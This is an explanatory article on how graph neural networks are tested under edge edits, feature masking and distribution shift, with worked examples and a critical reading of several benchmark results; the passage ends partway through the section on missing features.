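# How graph neural networks are tested for robustness and generalisation under structural edits, masked features and distribution shift

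## Graph neural networks and what it means to test them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. Molecules, citation records and payment networks have this form. A GNN computes a representation of each node (a list of numbers) by repeatedly combining it with the representations of the node's neighbours, and it makes predictions from the result. Every prediction therefore depends on the edges as well as on the nodes' own attributes. Predictions can be wrong if edges are incorrect, attributes are missing, or the graph differs from those in the training data. Researchers test how well whole GNNs, and single parts of them, work under these conditions.

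### Graphs as matrices

Two matrices describe a graph. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. Each row of the feature matrix $X$ holds one node's attributes.

Cora, a citation network, is a standard example. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) describes it as 2,708 documents (the nodes) with 5,429 citation links (the edges). Each row of $X$ has 1,433 entries recording the document's words but not their order, and each document belongs to one of seven classes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are chemical bonds, and a row of $X$ might record which element the atom is. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) uses QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules with at most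 nine heavy atoms each. Cora is one large graph while QM9 is many small ones, and this difference affects how a model is tested.

A structural edit adds or deletes an edge, which flips an entry of $A$, and the mirror entry too if the graph is undirected. Feature masking sets entries of $X$ to zero.

### One round of message passing

Gilmer and colleagues showed that at least eight earlier models fit a single scheme, message passing. Each node $v$ carries a state $h_v$, which starts out as its features. In one round, every neighbour $w$ sends $v$ a message, $v$ adds the messages up, and an update function turns the sum and the old state into a new state:

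$$m_v=\sum_{w\in N(v)}M(h_v,h_w,e_{vw}),\qquad h_v'=U(h_v,m_v)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $e_{vw}$ holds any features of the edge (such as bond type), and the model learns the functions $M$ and $U$ from data. After $k$ rounds, a node's state reflects nodes up to $k$ edges away.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the version that turns up most often in robustness tests. Its rule for going from layer $l$ to layer $l+1$ is

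$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

where $H^{(l)}$ stacks the states of all nodes and $H^{(0)}=X$. The matrix $\tilde A=A+I$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra edge from each node to itself, so that a node keeps part of its own state. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix of degrees (a node's degree is the number of its edges), counted with that extra edge. $W^{(l)}$ contains the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. For a single node the rule amounts to a weighted sum: the state of each neighbour $w$, and of $v$ itself, enters with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_v\tilde d_w}$, where $\tilde d$ is the degree with the self-edge included.

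Take a node $a$ with two neighbours, $b$ and $c$, and no other edges anywhere. Give each node a single feature, $x_a=3$, $x_b=2$ and $x_c=4$, and set the learned weight to 1. With self-edges the degrees are 3, 2 and 2. The new state of $a$ is then

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3\cdot3}}+\frac{2}{\sqrt{3\cdot2}}+\frac{4}{\sqrt{3\cdot2}}\approx1+0.82+1.63=3.45$$

and ReLU leaves it alone, since it is positive. Small edits to the same graph give:

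| Edit | Calculation | New state of $a$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | $3/3+2/\sqrt6+4/\sqrt6$ | 3.45 |
| delete the edge $a$–$c$ | $3/2+2/2$ | 2.50 |
| mask the feature of $c$ | $3/3+2/\sqrt6+0$ | 1.82 |
| add an edge $b$–$c$ | $3/3+2/3+4/3$ | 3.00 |

Deleting the edge and masking the feature both take away the 4 that $c$ contributed, yet the results differ, because a deletion also changes the degrees and hence every remaining weight. The last row is perhaps less expected. The new edge does not touch $a$ at all, and the state of $a$ still moves after a single layer. (This is a property of the GCN's normalisation. A GNN that simply added up its neighbours' features would leave $a$ unchanged in its first layer.)

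### Node-level and graph-level tasks

In a node-level task the model predicts a label for each node, such as the subject class of each document in Cora. Kipf and Welling train on 20 labelled documents per class, 140 in all, and test on 1,000 others. The test documents are in the same graph during training, with their features and citations visible and only their labels hidden. The test examples are therefore not independent, so deleting a single citation can change the predictions for several documents.

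Many node-level models do well because linked nodes tend to share a label, a property called homophily. Under heterophily, linked nodes mostly have different labels. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) classify the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed as homophilous, and the datasets Squirrel and Chameleon as heterophilous. Cora has seven classes, so an edit that adds an edge at random will usually join documents from different classes, unlike most existing edges. In a heterophilous graph, such an edge would not be unusual.

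In a graph-level task, the model predicts one label or number for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic or how much energy it takes to break it apart. This requires a readout, a function that combines all the node states into one prediction that doesn't depend on the order of the nodes. The readout can simply sum or average the states. Each graph is a separate example, so editing one molecule after training doesn't change the predictions for the others.

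### Swapping one part: the case of pooling

A GNN's replaceable components are the rule for combining neighbours, the readout and, in some models, a pooling layer, which shrinks the graph between rounds of message passing. To test a component, a researcher swaps it for another, keeps the data, the training procedure and the rest of the model fixed, and compares the results. *Torch Geometric Pool* (Abate, Marisca and Bianchi, 2025) introduces a software library for testing pooling layers this way. The library gives 20 pooling methods the same interface, so a researcher can swap them by changing a setting instead of rewriting the model.

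Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Graph Pooling Benchmark*, sort pooling layers into two families. *Node dropping* gives every node a score, selects the $k$ nodes with the highest scores, and coarsens the graph to those nodes and the edges among them. Gao and Ji (2019), in *Graph U-Nets*, compute the score by projecting the node's features $x_i$ onto a learned vector $p$:

$$y_i=\frac{x_i\,p}{\lVert p\rVert}$$

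They then keep the rows and columns of $A$ that belong to the top $k$ nodes, and multiply each kept node's features by its score, squashed to lie between 0 and 1. Training depends on this multiplication, because selection alone is all-or-nothing and would give the training algorithm no gradient for improving $p$.

*Node clustering* assigns nodes to clusters, and each cluster becomes one node of the smaller graph. In DiffPool, the method of Ying, Morris and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Differentiable Pooling*, one GNN computes node states $Z$ and another computes an assignment matrix $S$. Row $i$ of $S$ states what share of node $i$ goes to each cluster, and the shares add up to 1. The coarsened graph has

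$$X'=S^\top Z,\qquad A'=S^\top AS$$

A path of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, shows the difference. Suppose node dropping keeps nodes 1 and 3. No edge joins them, so the pooled graph consists of two isolated nodes and message passing stops. Gao and Ji guard against this by taking the rows and columns from $A^2$, which links nodes two steps apart. Now suppose clustering puts 1 and 2 wholly in one cluster and 3 and 4 wholly in another. Then

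$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

where the 1 is the edge between 2 and 3, and each 2 is an edge inside a cluster, counted from both ends. All four nodes still contribute. The price is computation: *Graph Pooling for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes node dropping as more efficient and easier to apply to large graphs, but as inevitably losing information.

There is reason to expect the families to react differently to edits. If the nodes ranked $k$ and $k+1$ have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the input can swap them and so replace one with the other in the pooled graph, whereas the shares in $S$ shift gradually. Whether this matters in practice has to be tested. The two-way division is partly a convention. *Graph-dependent pooling* (2026) adds a third group that contracts edges, and *BN-Pool* (2025) divides methods into score-based, "one-every-K" and soft-clustering.

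It is hard to change the pooling method while keeping everything else fixed. DiffPool, for example, adds two terms to the training objective, one that encourages neighbouring nodes to share a cluster and one that pushes each node towards a single cluster. Switching to DiffPool therefore changes the training objective as well as how the model shrinks graphs. Abate and colleagues also stress that the best pooling method depends on the dataset, the task and the rest of the model, so a ranking obtained with one architecture may not carry over to another. A useful control is the same model with no pooling layer, just a sum or average at the end. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) treats this plain readout, when well tuned, as the default against which anything more elaborate has to be justified.

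### Three things called robustness

Here, $G=(A,X)$ is a graph, $y$ is its correct label (or the label of one node, in a node-level task) and $f$ is the trained model. People use "robustness" for at least three different quantities.

One is average performance under random corruption. The researcher picks a distribution $C$ of corruptions, for instance "delete each edge with probability 0.1", and measures

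$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P\left(f(c(G))=y\right)\right]$$

The definition comes from image recognition, where *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) distinguished it from worst-case performance. The resulting score depends on $C$, and errors in real graphs may not follow the distribution the researcher picked.

Worst-case performance asks instead whether the prediction survives *every* edit within a budget $\Delta$, the number of changes an attacker may make. Ngo and colleagues write the budget as a limit on the total change to both matrices:

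$$\sum_{u,i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}|+\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta$$

Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of nodes, so with $\Delta=1$ there are that many ways to add or delete one edge. If the model classifies a document correctly after all but one of these edits, its average accuracy on that document rounds to 100%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. With $\Delta=2$ there are about 6.7 trillion pairs of edits, so nobody checks them one by one. Instead, an attack algorithm searches for a damaging edit, but one may exist even if the search fails.

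The timing of the attack matters too. In an *evasion* attack, the attacker edits the graph after the model has trained on the clean version. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker edits the graph before training, so the model learns from the damaged graph. Poisoning can corrupt the learned weights, but the model may also adapt to the damage. Random corruption can also be applied before or after training, so a result means little unless the reader knows whether the training data were corrupted as well.

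The remaining quantity is performance on data from a different distribution than the training data, such as larger molecules or papers from later years. Data that resemble the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and data that differ from them in some chosen way are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

These categories overlap. An attacker can cause a distribution shift on purpose, as *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) notes, and deleting a tenth of all edges also changes the distribution of graphs. Still, separating corruption from shift, as Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, has a practical benefit. A corrupted graph has a clean version with the same label, so the damage can be measured directly. OOD graphs have no such counterparts in the ID set. If a model does worse on large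 molecules, the shift may be to blame, or large molecules may simply be harder, even for a model trained on them.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of graphs and labels factors as $P(G,Y)=P(Y\mid G)\,P(G)$, and either factor can change between training and test. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, a benchmark that constructs both kinds of change, use the standard definitions:

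- **Covariate shift:** $P^{\text{train}}(G)\neq P^{\text{test}}(G)$, while $P(Y\mid G)$ stays the same. The inputs change, and the relation between input and label does not.
- **Concept shift:** $P^{\text{train}}(Y\mid G)\neq P^{\text{test}}(Y\mid G)$, while $P(G)$ stays the same. The same input now goes with different labels.

Training on small molecules and testing on large ones is treated as a covariate shift, on the assumption that the same chemistry governs both. In *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) divide covariate shifts on graphs into shifts in structure, size and features.

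Concept shift is trickier, as one of the datasets in *GOOD* shows. It turns coloured handwritten digits into graphs. In a simplified version with only the digits 0 and 1, half of the images are red and half green. In training, 90% of red images are zeros and 90% of green images are ones. In the test data the proportions are reversed, so a model that relies only on colour scores 90% in training and 10% in the test. But red zeros have also gone from 45% of the data to 5%, so the distribution of inputs has changed as well. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that concept shift inevitably brings some covariate shift when part of the input fully determines the label. Here the shape of the digit determines the label in both training and test data, so $P(Y\mid G)$ for the *complete* input stays the same while $P(Y\mid\text{colour})$ changes. "Concept shift" in graph benchmarks often means this narrower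 kind of change.

It is hard to isolate either shift in real data. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that doing so properly requires either synthetic graphs or real graphs with synthetic features.

### The measures

One example illustrates most of the metrics. A model classifies 100 accounts in a payment network, 90 honest and 10 fraudulent. It labels 88 of the honest accounts and 4 of the fraudulent ones correctly. The F1 score of a class is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of class members the model labels correctly, $FP$ the number of non-members it assigns to the class, and $FN$ the number of members it misses. The honest class scores 0.96 and the fraudulent class 0.50.

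| Metric | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | share of predictions that are correct | 92 of 100 accounts: 92% |
| Micro-F1 | F1 from counts pooled over all classes; equals accuracy when each item has exactly one label | $2\cdot92/(2\cdot92+8+8)=0.92$ |
| Macro-F1 | plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so rare classes weigh as much as common ones | $(0.96+0.50)/2=0.73$ |
| AUROC | chance that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing) | frauds score 0.9 and 0.4, honest accounts 0.5 and 0.1: 3 of 4 pairs in the right order, 0.75 |
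| Misclassification rate | share of attacked nodes that the model gets wrong after the attack | 15 of 50 targets flip: 30% |
| Drop | clean score minus corrupted score, or ID score minus OOD score | accuracy falls from 92% to 85%: 7 points |

The choice of metric can hide a failure. If 90% of accounts are honest, a model that labels every account honest has 90% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.47. AUROC measures how well the scores rank the accounts, so it can stay high even when the cut-off between the classes is badly placed.

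A higher misclassification rate means a less robust model. Ngo and colleagues calculate the rate over the 50 nodes they attack in each experiment, all chosen from nodes the model had classified correctly, so a rate of 30% does not mean that accuracy on the whole graph fell by 30 points.

Drop, which Guo and colleagues report for both corruption and shift, has a different weakness: it can favour models that scored poorly to begin with. A model that goes from 60% to 58% has a smaller drop than one that goes from 90% to 85%, but the second is the better choice for corrupted data. A drop is only interpretable alongside the starting score.

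## Adding and deleting edges at random

The simplest robustness test adds or deletes a graph's edges at random and measures how much the model's score drops. The researcher chooses a rate, such as 50%, changes edges at that rate, and scores the model on the resulting graph. The researcher repeats this several times with different random seeds (a seed fixes a program's random choices), then reports the average and standard deviation of these scores, along with the drop from the score on the original graph.

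Deleting edges at random simulates real links that are missing from the data, and adding them simulates false links. *When LLM Agents Meet Graph Optimization* (2025) covers both in a classification of nine kinds of defect in text-attributed graphs, whose nodes carry text. The text, structure and labels can each be sparse, noisy or imbalanced. The OpenRTAG benchmark of July 2026 uses the same classification.

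A 50% deletion rate means that each edge is removed with probability one half, but a 50% addition rate could be a share of the existing edges or of the places where a new edge could go, which are far more numerous. The version of Cora in Wang and colleagues' pooling benchmark has 5,278 distinct edges and 3.66 million pairs of documents with no edge between them. Adding 50% could mean adding 2,639 edges, half the existing number, which would give the average document about 6 neighbours. It could also mean adding 1.83 million edges, enough to fill half the free places, which would give the average document about 1,350 neighbours.

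### The design of the pooling benchmark

Wang and colleagues first posted their benchmark in June 2024, with 15 pooling methods and 21 datasets. The current version has 17 methods and 28 datasets, and covers graph classification, graph regression and node classification.

For graph classification, every model has three GCN layers, two pooling layers and an average over the remaining nodes, and only the pooling method changes. For each method and dataset, Wang and colleagues tune settings such as the share of nodes to keep, then train for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They split most datasets into 70% of graphs for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Node classification needs a prediction even for the nodes that a pooling layer drops, so the model is a U-Net, which shrinks the graph, restores it to full size and combines the result with the node states from before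 pooling. For this task, they use five-fold cross-validation, testing on a different fifth of the nodes in each of five rounds.

The noise test adds or removes edges "with a probability of 50%". The paper does not state what this probability means for added edges, or whether the noise is also applied to the training graphs, which would give the models a chance to adapt to it.

### Why added edges cost more in citation networks

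These are the accuracies, in percent, for TopKPool, a node-dropping layer:

| Network | Clean | Edges added | Edges deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 88.91 | 73.90 | 85.01 |
| Citeseer | 77.56 | 62.64 | 75.31 |
| Pubmed | 86.13 | 71.06 | 85.46 |

Adding edges at random lowered scores by about 15 points on each network, while deleting them lowered scores by 3.9, 2.3 and 0.7 points. Additions also did more harm than deletions with the other pooling methods tested.

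Homophily explains most of this. Let $h$ be the share of edges that join documents of the same class, and $r$ the chance that two random documents share a class. If the researcher adds $\alpha$ random edges for every existing one, the share becomes

$$h'=\frac{h+\alpha r}{1+\alpha}$$

Suppose that $h=0.8$ and that Cora's seven classes are equally large, so $r=1/7$. Adding edges at random with $\alpha=0.5$ lowers the share of same-class edges to 0.58. Random deletion leaves the expected share at 0.8, because every edge is equally likely to be removed.

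The same thing happens around a single document. If it has four neighbours, three of them in its own class, two random additions bring the expected number of same-class neighbours to about 3.3 out of 6, or 55%. Two random deletions leave an average of 1.5 out of 2, which is still 75%.

Adding edges also reduces the weight of the document's own words. In a GCN layer, the weight on a node's own state is 1/5 when the node has four neighbours. Adding two neighbours lowers it to 1/7, and removing two raises it to 1/3.

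But deletion can leave a document with no neighbours, so the model must classify it from its words alone. The chance of this is 1 in 2 for a document with one neighbour and 1 in 16 for a document with four. Additions reduce the share of neighbours in the right class from 80% to 58%, but the other 42% are spread over six classes, about 7% each, so the right class still dominates.

The formula also helps clarify what the 50% refers to. If it meant half of all unconnected node pairs, $\alpha$ would be about 347 and the share would be 0.145, almost exactly the 1/7 expected in a graph with random edges. It is hard to see how a GCN could then classify 74% of documents correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore most likely added half as many edges as the graph already had, though this is inferred from their scores. The estimate is rough and doesn't explain why Pubmed, with three classes, loses almost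 exactly as much as Cora.

The choice of pooling method matters much less than whether edges are added or deleted. On Cora, all nine methods score between 85.0 and 85.9 when edges are deleted, and between 69.5 and 75.8 when edges are added. The noise results don't include the same network without pooling, which scores 89.48 on clean Cora data, better than all but one of the pooling methods. Without that control, the results can't show whether pooling protects a model against bad edges or makes it more vulnerable.

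Wang and colleagues also test three small networks of university web pages, Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, which are standard examples of heterophily. Deletion again does less harm than addition for every method on all three, but the size of the drop on Cornell is unclear. TopKPool scores 49.09 there on the clean graph and 61.73 with half the edges deleted, an apparent gain of almost 13 points. The June 2024 version of the paper gives the clean score as 79.99, which would make the change a drop of 18 points. The 31-point gap between the two clean scores is far too large to be chance, so something in the set-up must have changed, but it has not been identified.

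### Molecules, proteins and small test sets

For molecules the pattern reverses, and deleting edges lowers accuracy more than adding them. NCI1 is a dataset of 4,110 chemical compounds, labelled by whether they act against certain cancer cells. On it, SAGPool, a layer that drops nodes based on scores from a GNN, reaches 73.10% accuracy on clean graphs, 67.53% with added edges and 61.64% with deleted edges.

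The homophily argument doesn't apply to molecules, since the label belongs to the whole molecule. It probably matters more that a molecule can lose few bonds before it breaks into fragments. The average compound in NCI1 has 30 atoms and 32 bonds. Deleting half the bonds leaves at least 14 separate fragments, while adding 16 false bonds keeps every true bond in place.

Other graph-level results look odd. JustBalancePool, a clustering method, scores higher on the PROTEINS dataset when the graphs have random extra edges (75.00) than when they are clean (68.85), which, taken at face value, would mean that false edges improve the model.

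The size of the test set makes this less mysterious. If a model classifies a share $p$ of graphs correctly, its score on $n$ random test graphs has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

PROTEINS has 1,113 graphs, so a 15% test set has about 167, and the standard error at 70% accuracy is about 3.5 points. Averaging over runs reduces this error only if the runs use different splits. Eight methods, four datasets and two kinds of edit give 64 comparisons, so a few large differences should arise by chance. The clean score is also the more suspect of the two, because in June 2024 JustBalancePool scored 73.17 on clean graphs and 70.12 with added edges, which is an ordinary drop.

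The clean and corrupted PROTEINS scores also seem to come from different test sets, in which case part of any drop is just the difference between those sets. Three runs on 164 test graphs make 492 predictions, and all sixteen scores with edited edges are whole multiples of 1/492. The clean scores of the same eight methods fit 168 test graphs, not 164, and 168 is the number left from 1,113 after taking out 70% and 15%, each rounded down.

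PANPool, another node-dropping method, averages 39.63% accuracy on PROTEINS with added edges, with a standard deviation of 42.27. With deleted edges, the figures are similar, at 38.62% and 42.97. Three runs with accuracies between 0 and 100% can only produce such figures if one run scores above 80% and the other two below 40%. No pooling method averages more than 76% on PROTEINS even with clean graphs, so the high run is as suspect as the low ones. Failed training or a faulty split explains these results better than sensitivity to edges does.

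MUTAG is the most fragile dataset in the test. It has 188 molecules, and the scores are consistent with a test set of 29, so one molecule changes the score by 3.4 points and the standard error at 80% accuracy is 7.4 points. TopKPool scores 82.76 clean, 86.21 with added edges and 87.36 with deleted edges, or an average of 24, 25 and 25.3 correct molecules per run. Wang and colleagues attribute TopKPool's strong results on MUTAG to a selection mechanism that is less sensitive to local noise, but a difference of about one molecule could be due to chance.

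Coincidences are also common with so few test graphs. KMISPool, which keeps nodes that lie a minimum number of steps apart, scores exactly 80.46 on MUTAG in all three conditions, which could well be luck. With deleted edges, the three clustering methods score 66.18, 65.05 and 64.18 on NCI1, and their scores and standard deviations are identical on NCI109. Luck is not a plausible explanation here, because these are different datasets with over 600 test graphs each. One set of results is almost certainly a copying error.

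### Are clustering layers more robust?

Wang and colleagues conclude that node clustering withstands noise better than node dropping, but their scores support this only weakly. The conclusion would fit how the methods work, since node dropping uses a top-$k$ cut-off to keep or remove each node entirely, while clustering divides nodes among clusters in shares that can change gradually.

The table gives averages over four node-dropping methods (TopKPool, SAGPool, ASAPool and KMISPool) and the three clustering methods in the test (DiffPool, MincutPool and JustBalancePool). It leaves out PANPool because of the failed runs.

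| Dataset | Clean: dropping | Clean: clustering | Added: dropping | Added: clustering | Deleted: dropping | Deleted: clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROTEINS | 72.4 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| NCI1 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 72.5 | 65.6 | 65.1 |
| NCI109 | 71.1 | 75.3 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 66.6 | 65.1 |
| MUTAG | 79.3 | 82.4 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 75.9 | 76.2 |

If robustness is measured by the score on edited graphs, clustering beats node dropping on three of the four datasets when edges are added and roughly matches it when edges are deleted. But most of clustering's lead on NCI1 and NCI109 is already present on the unedited graphs. Clustering does worse when robustness is measured by the drop in score. Averaged over the four datasets, it loses 3.5 points when edges are added and 6.6 when they are deleted, while node dropping without PANPool loses 0.7 and 3.7. Including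 PANPool raises the node-dropping losses to 3.2 and 5.7, which are still no worse than clustering's.

This isn't good evidence for the opposite claim either. Without MUTAG, adding edges lowers the scores by nearly the same amount for clustering (1.6 points) and dropping (1.3 points), and the gap between them when edges are deleted depends partly on the duplicated scores.

Rankings also change between versions of the benchmark. In the June 2024 version, KMISPool's score on NCI1 fell from 79.06 to 62.85 when the researchers added edges, the largest drop of the eight methods. In the current version it falls from 73.15 to 72.66, the smallest drop. Anyone choosing a pooling layer for noisy graphs would do better to run the test on their own data, with many seeds and the same test graphs each time.

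### Deletion across twelve kinds of model

Guo and colleagues compare whole models instead of components. Their benchmark, GRL-Safety (May 2026), covers twelve methods and 25 text-attributed graphs:

- DeepWalk and Node2vec compute a vector for each node from random walks along the edges, and ignore the node's text.
- GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE are GNNs that learn from labels. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GraphSAGE combines a sample of the neighbours.
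- BGRL and GraphMAE first train without labels, for instance by reconstructing hidden features.
- GFT, GIT, UniGraph2, OFA and LLaGA are graph foundation models, meant to carry over from one graph or task to another.

All the methods that use text receive the same input, in which the language model Sentence-BERT represents each text as a list of 768 numbers. The seven methods in the last two groups also pretrain on the same nine graphs. Each experiment runs with five seeds, which change the model's starting weights but not the data split, so the reported standard deviations don't include variation between splits.

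The edge test only deletes, at rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. These are some of the results at 50%, averaged over Citeseer, Pubmed, DBLP (another academic network) and WikiCS (a network of web articles):

| Method | Accuracy after deletion | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWalk | 50.2 | 9.63 |
| Node2vec | 49.6 | 9.84 |
| GAT | 73.7 | 1.51 |
| GIT | 71.1 | 3.00 |
| UniGraph2 | 68.9 | 1.42 |
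| OFA | 64.0 | 5.89 |

DeepWalk and Node2vec are affected most, as expected of methods that use only the edges. If a node loses all its edges, its random walks never leave it, and its vector carries no information about its class. Both methods must have computed their vectors from the thinned graph, because they don't use individual edges when making predictions, and a later deletion would have had no effect.

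Among the foundation models, the drop ranges from 1.42 points for UniGraph2 to 5.89 for OFA. UniGraph2 has a slightly smaller drop than GAT but scores almost 5 points lower on the damaged graphs, so GAT is the better choice here for someone who expects missing links and can train on labels.

GAT's small drop could mean that it copes well with missing links or that it barely needed the edges. A model that ignored the edges and classified each node by its text would have no drop at all. GRL-Safety includes no such model, so its results can't show which explanation is right. Whether the datasets need the edges has to be tested separately. The test also leaves out added edges, which did far more damage than deletions in the pooling benchmark's citation networks, so a drop of 1.5 points under deletion is little evidence of how GAT would handle false links.

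### Seven ways to remove edges

Real graphs don't always lose edges uniformly. Engineers may also remove edges on purpose to save memory, and can then choose which ones to keep. *Learning on Incomplete Graphs* (Hassan and Arifuzzaman, 2026) compared seven removal strategies on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, using small two-layer versions of GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT. None of the strategies targets the edges whose loss would most harm the model's performance, as an attacker would.

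They remove the edges first and train on what is left, with the same training and test nodes each time and five seeds per setting. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can learn from a thinned graph, and not how a finished model copes with sudden damage. Their main measure is accuracy retention, the accuracy on the thinned graph as a percentage of the accuracy on the full one:

| Strategy | What it keeps or removes | Average retention | Retention with at least 70% of edges gone |
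| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-$k$ similarity | keeps each node's $k$ most similar neighbours, judged by features | 94.63% | 83.33% |
| Spectral | keeps edges that preserve the graph's overall connectivity | 91.49% | 82.17% |
| Random | removes edges uniformly | 90.42% | 81.97% |
| Similarity threshold | removes the least similar pairs in the whole graph | 89.83% | 81.17% |
| Local degree | keeps each node's best-connected neighbours | 87.59% | 82.53% |
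| Hub removal | removes edges at the nodes of highest degree | 84.07% | 81.45% |
| $k$-core | keeps only the part where every node has at least $k$ neighbours | 82.69% | 76.46% |

Top-$k$ similarity ranks first, plausibly because documents with similar words tend to share a class. Keeping the most similar neighbours should therefore raise the share of same-class edges, while random deletion leaves that share unchanged.

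The average retention exaggerates the differences between strategies, however. Hassan and Arifuzzaman vary the removal rate from 0 to 100% for most strategies, but vary $k$ from 1 to 10 for those that use it. The average document in Cora has about four neighbours, so keeping the ten most similar ones removes very few edges. The average for top-$k$ similarity therefore includes many graphs that have lost few edges, while the average for random removal includes graphs with few edges or none left. When at least 70% of the edges are gone, six of the seven strategies are within about 2 points of one another, with random removal in the middle, and only $k$-core is clearly worse. A fair ranking would compare the strategies at equal numbers of removed edges.

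With at least half the edges removed, GCN retains 84.47% of its accuracy, GAT 84.21% and GraphSAGE 80.26%. Hassan and Arifuzzaman suggest that GAT benefits from its ability to reweight the remaining neighbours. This may be true, but GCN retains about as much accuracy without that ability.

The differences between datasets are larger. Averaged over all strategies and models, retention is 94.37% on Pubmed, 88.02% on Citeseer and 83.64% on Cora. In the pooling benchmark, random deletion also harms TopKPool least on Pubmed and most on Cora, even though Wang and colleagues used a different architecture and split. How much missing edges harm a model seems to depend at least as much on the graph as on the model.

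## Masking and corrupting node features

A GNN's other input is the feature matrix $X$, and researchers damage it in three ways. They mask single entries, so that a document in Cora loses a random selection of its words. They mask whole nodes, so that some documents lose all their words. They also add a random number from a normal distribution (Gaussian noise) to every entry.

The effect of a given masking rate can depend heavily on whether it applies to individual entries of $X$ or to whole nodes. The average document in Cora has about 18 of the 1,433 words in the dataset's vocabulary. Masking half the entries leaves it with about 9, while masking half the nodes leaves half the documents with no words, so the model must classify them from their neighbours. In molecules, if each row of $X$ has a single 1 that marks the atom's element, both kinds of masking hide the element of about half the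 atoms.

### Masking in the pooling benchmark

Wang and colleagues mask node features at random with a probability of 50%, which could mean masking single entries or whole nodes. On Cora, TopKPool scores 88.91% with clean features and 87.70% with masked ones, a drop of 1.2 points. The same model's score falls by 3.9 points when edges are deleted and by 15 points when edges are added.

Masking reduces accuracy more for molecules than for documents. Averaged over eight pooling methods, accuracy falls by 7.7 points on NCI1 and 6.2 on NCI109. An atom's only feature is its element, whereas a document with half its words masked usually still has a recognisable subject. On PROTEINS, average accuracy rises by 0.3 points, which is well within the error for such a small test set.

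These results don't support the claim that clustering layers are more robust than node-dropping ones. Masking lowers scores by almost the same amount for both families on NCI1 (7.8 points for clustering, 7.6 for dropping), and by more for clustering on NCI109 (8.0 points against 5.1). Clustering layers still score higher after masking, but by less than before.

### Gaussian noise on text embeddings

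GRL-Safety, the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to the 768 numbers that represent each node's text. The noise has five strengths, from 0.1 to 2.0 on a relative scale. These are some of the average drops in accuracy at the highest strength, next to the drops when half the edges disappear:

| Method | Drop with feature noise | Drop with edges deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAT | 1.29 | 1.51 |
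| UniGraph2 | 5.23 | 1.42 |
| GIT | 9.47 | 3.00 |
| OFA | 11.98 | 5.89 |

UniGraph2 performs well with missing edges and less well with noisy text. LLaGA is more stable than UniGraph2 under feature noise, but its performance drops when edges are removed. Neither kind of damage affects GAT much, while both affect OFA. Guo and colleagues conclude that the choice of model should depend on the kind of damage expected, and their results support this.

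An average can also hide differences between datasets. On Citeseer, GIT scores 49.9% with noisy features and 61.5% with half the edges deleted. The gap is similar on WikiCS (63.0% and 75.8%), but on DBLP and Pubmed the two scores are within 1.3 points of each other.

GAT's small drop is surprising for noise this strong. It is probably partly because the noise averages out. If a difference between two classes is spread evenly over 768 numbers, adding them up multiplies the signal by 768 but independent noise only by $\sqrt{768}\approx28$. Averaging over neighbours reduces the noise further. But averaging can't fully explain the small drop, because OFA starts from the same 768 numbers and loses 12 points.

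### Why masking barely affects Cora

Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* that the standard datasets make almost any model look robust to missing features. Cora's feature matrix is 98.73% zeros, because most words don't occur in most documents, so setting half of all entries to zero changes only about 0.6% of them. Citeseer's matrix is 99.15% zeros and Pubmed's is 89.98%.

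Their experiments on Cora compare several ways of filling in missing node features. The table gives F1 scores for two of them. Feature propagation (FP) estimates missing values by spreading the known ones along the edges, and zero-filling sets all missing values to zero.

| Share missing | FP, single entries | Zeros, single entries | FP, whole nodes | Zeros, whole nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
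| 0% | 0.882 | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.882 | 0.856 | 0.854 | 0.841 |
| 90% | 0.860 | 0.826 | 0.806 | 0.661 |
| 99% | 0.066 | 0.655 | 0.606 | 0.294 |

FP's score does not drop when half the entries are missing, and it drops 2 points when 90% are missing. This is plausible because, with 90% missing, a document still has 1.8 words on average, and the document and four neighbours together have about 9. With 99% missing, all five together have less than one word on average.

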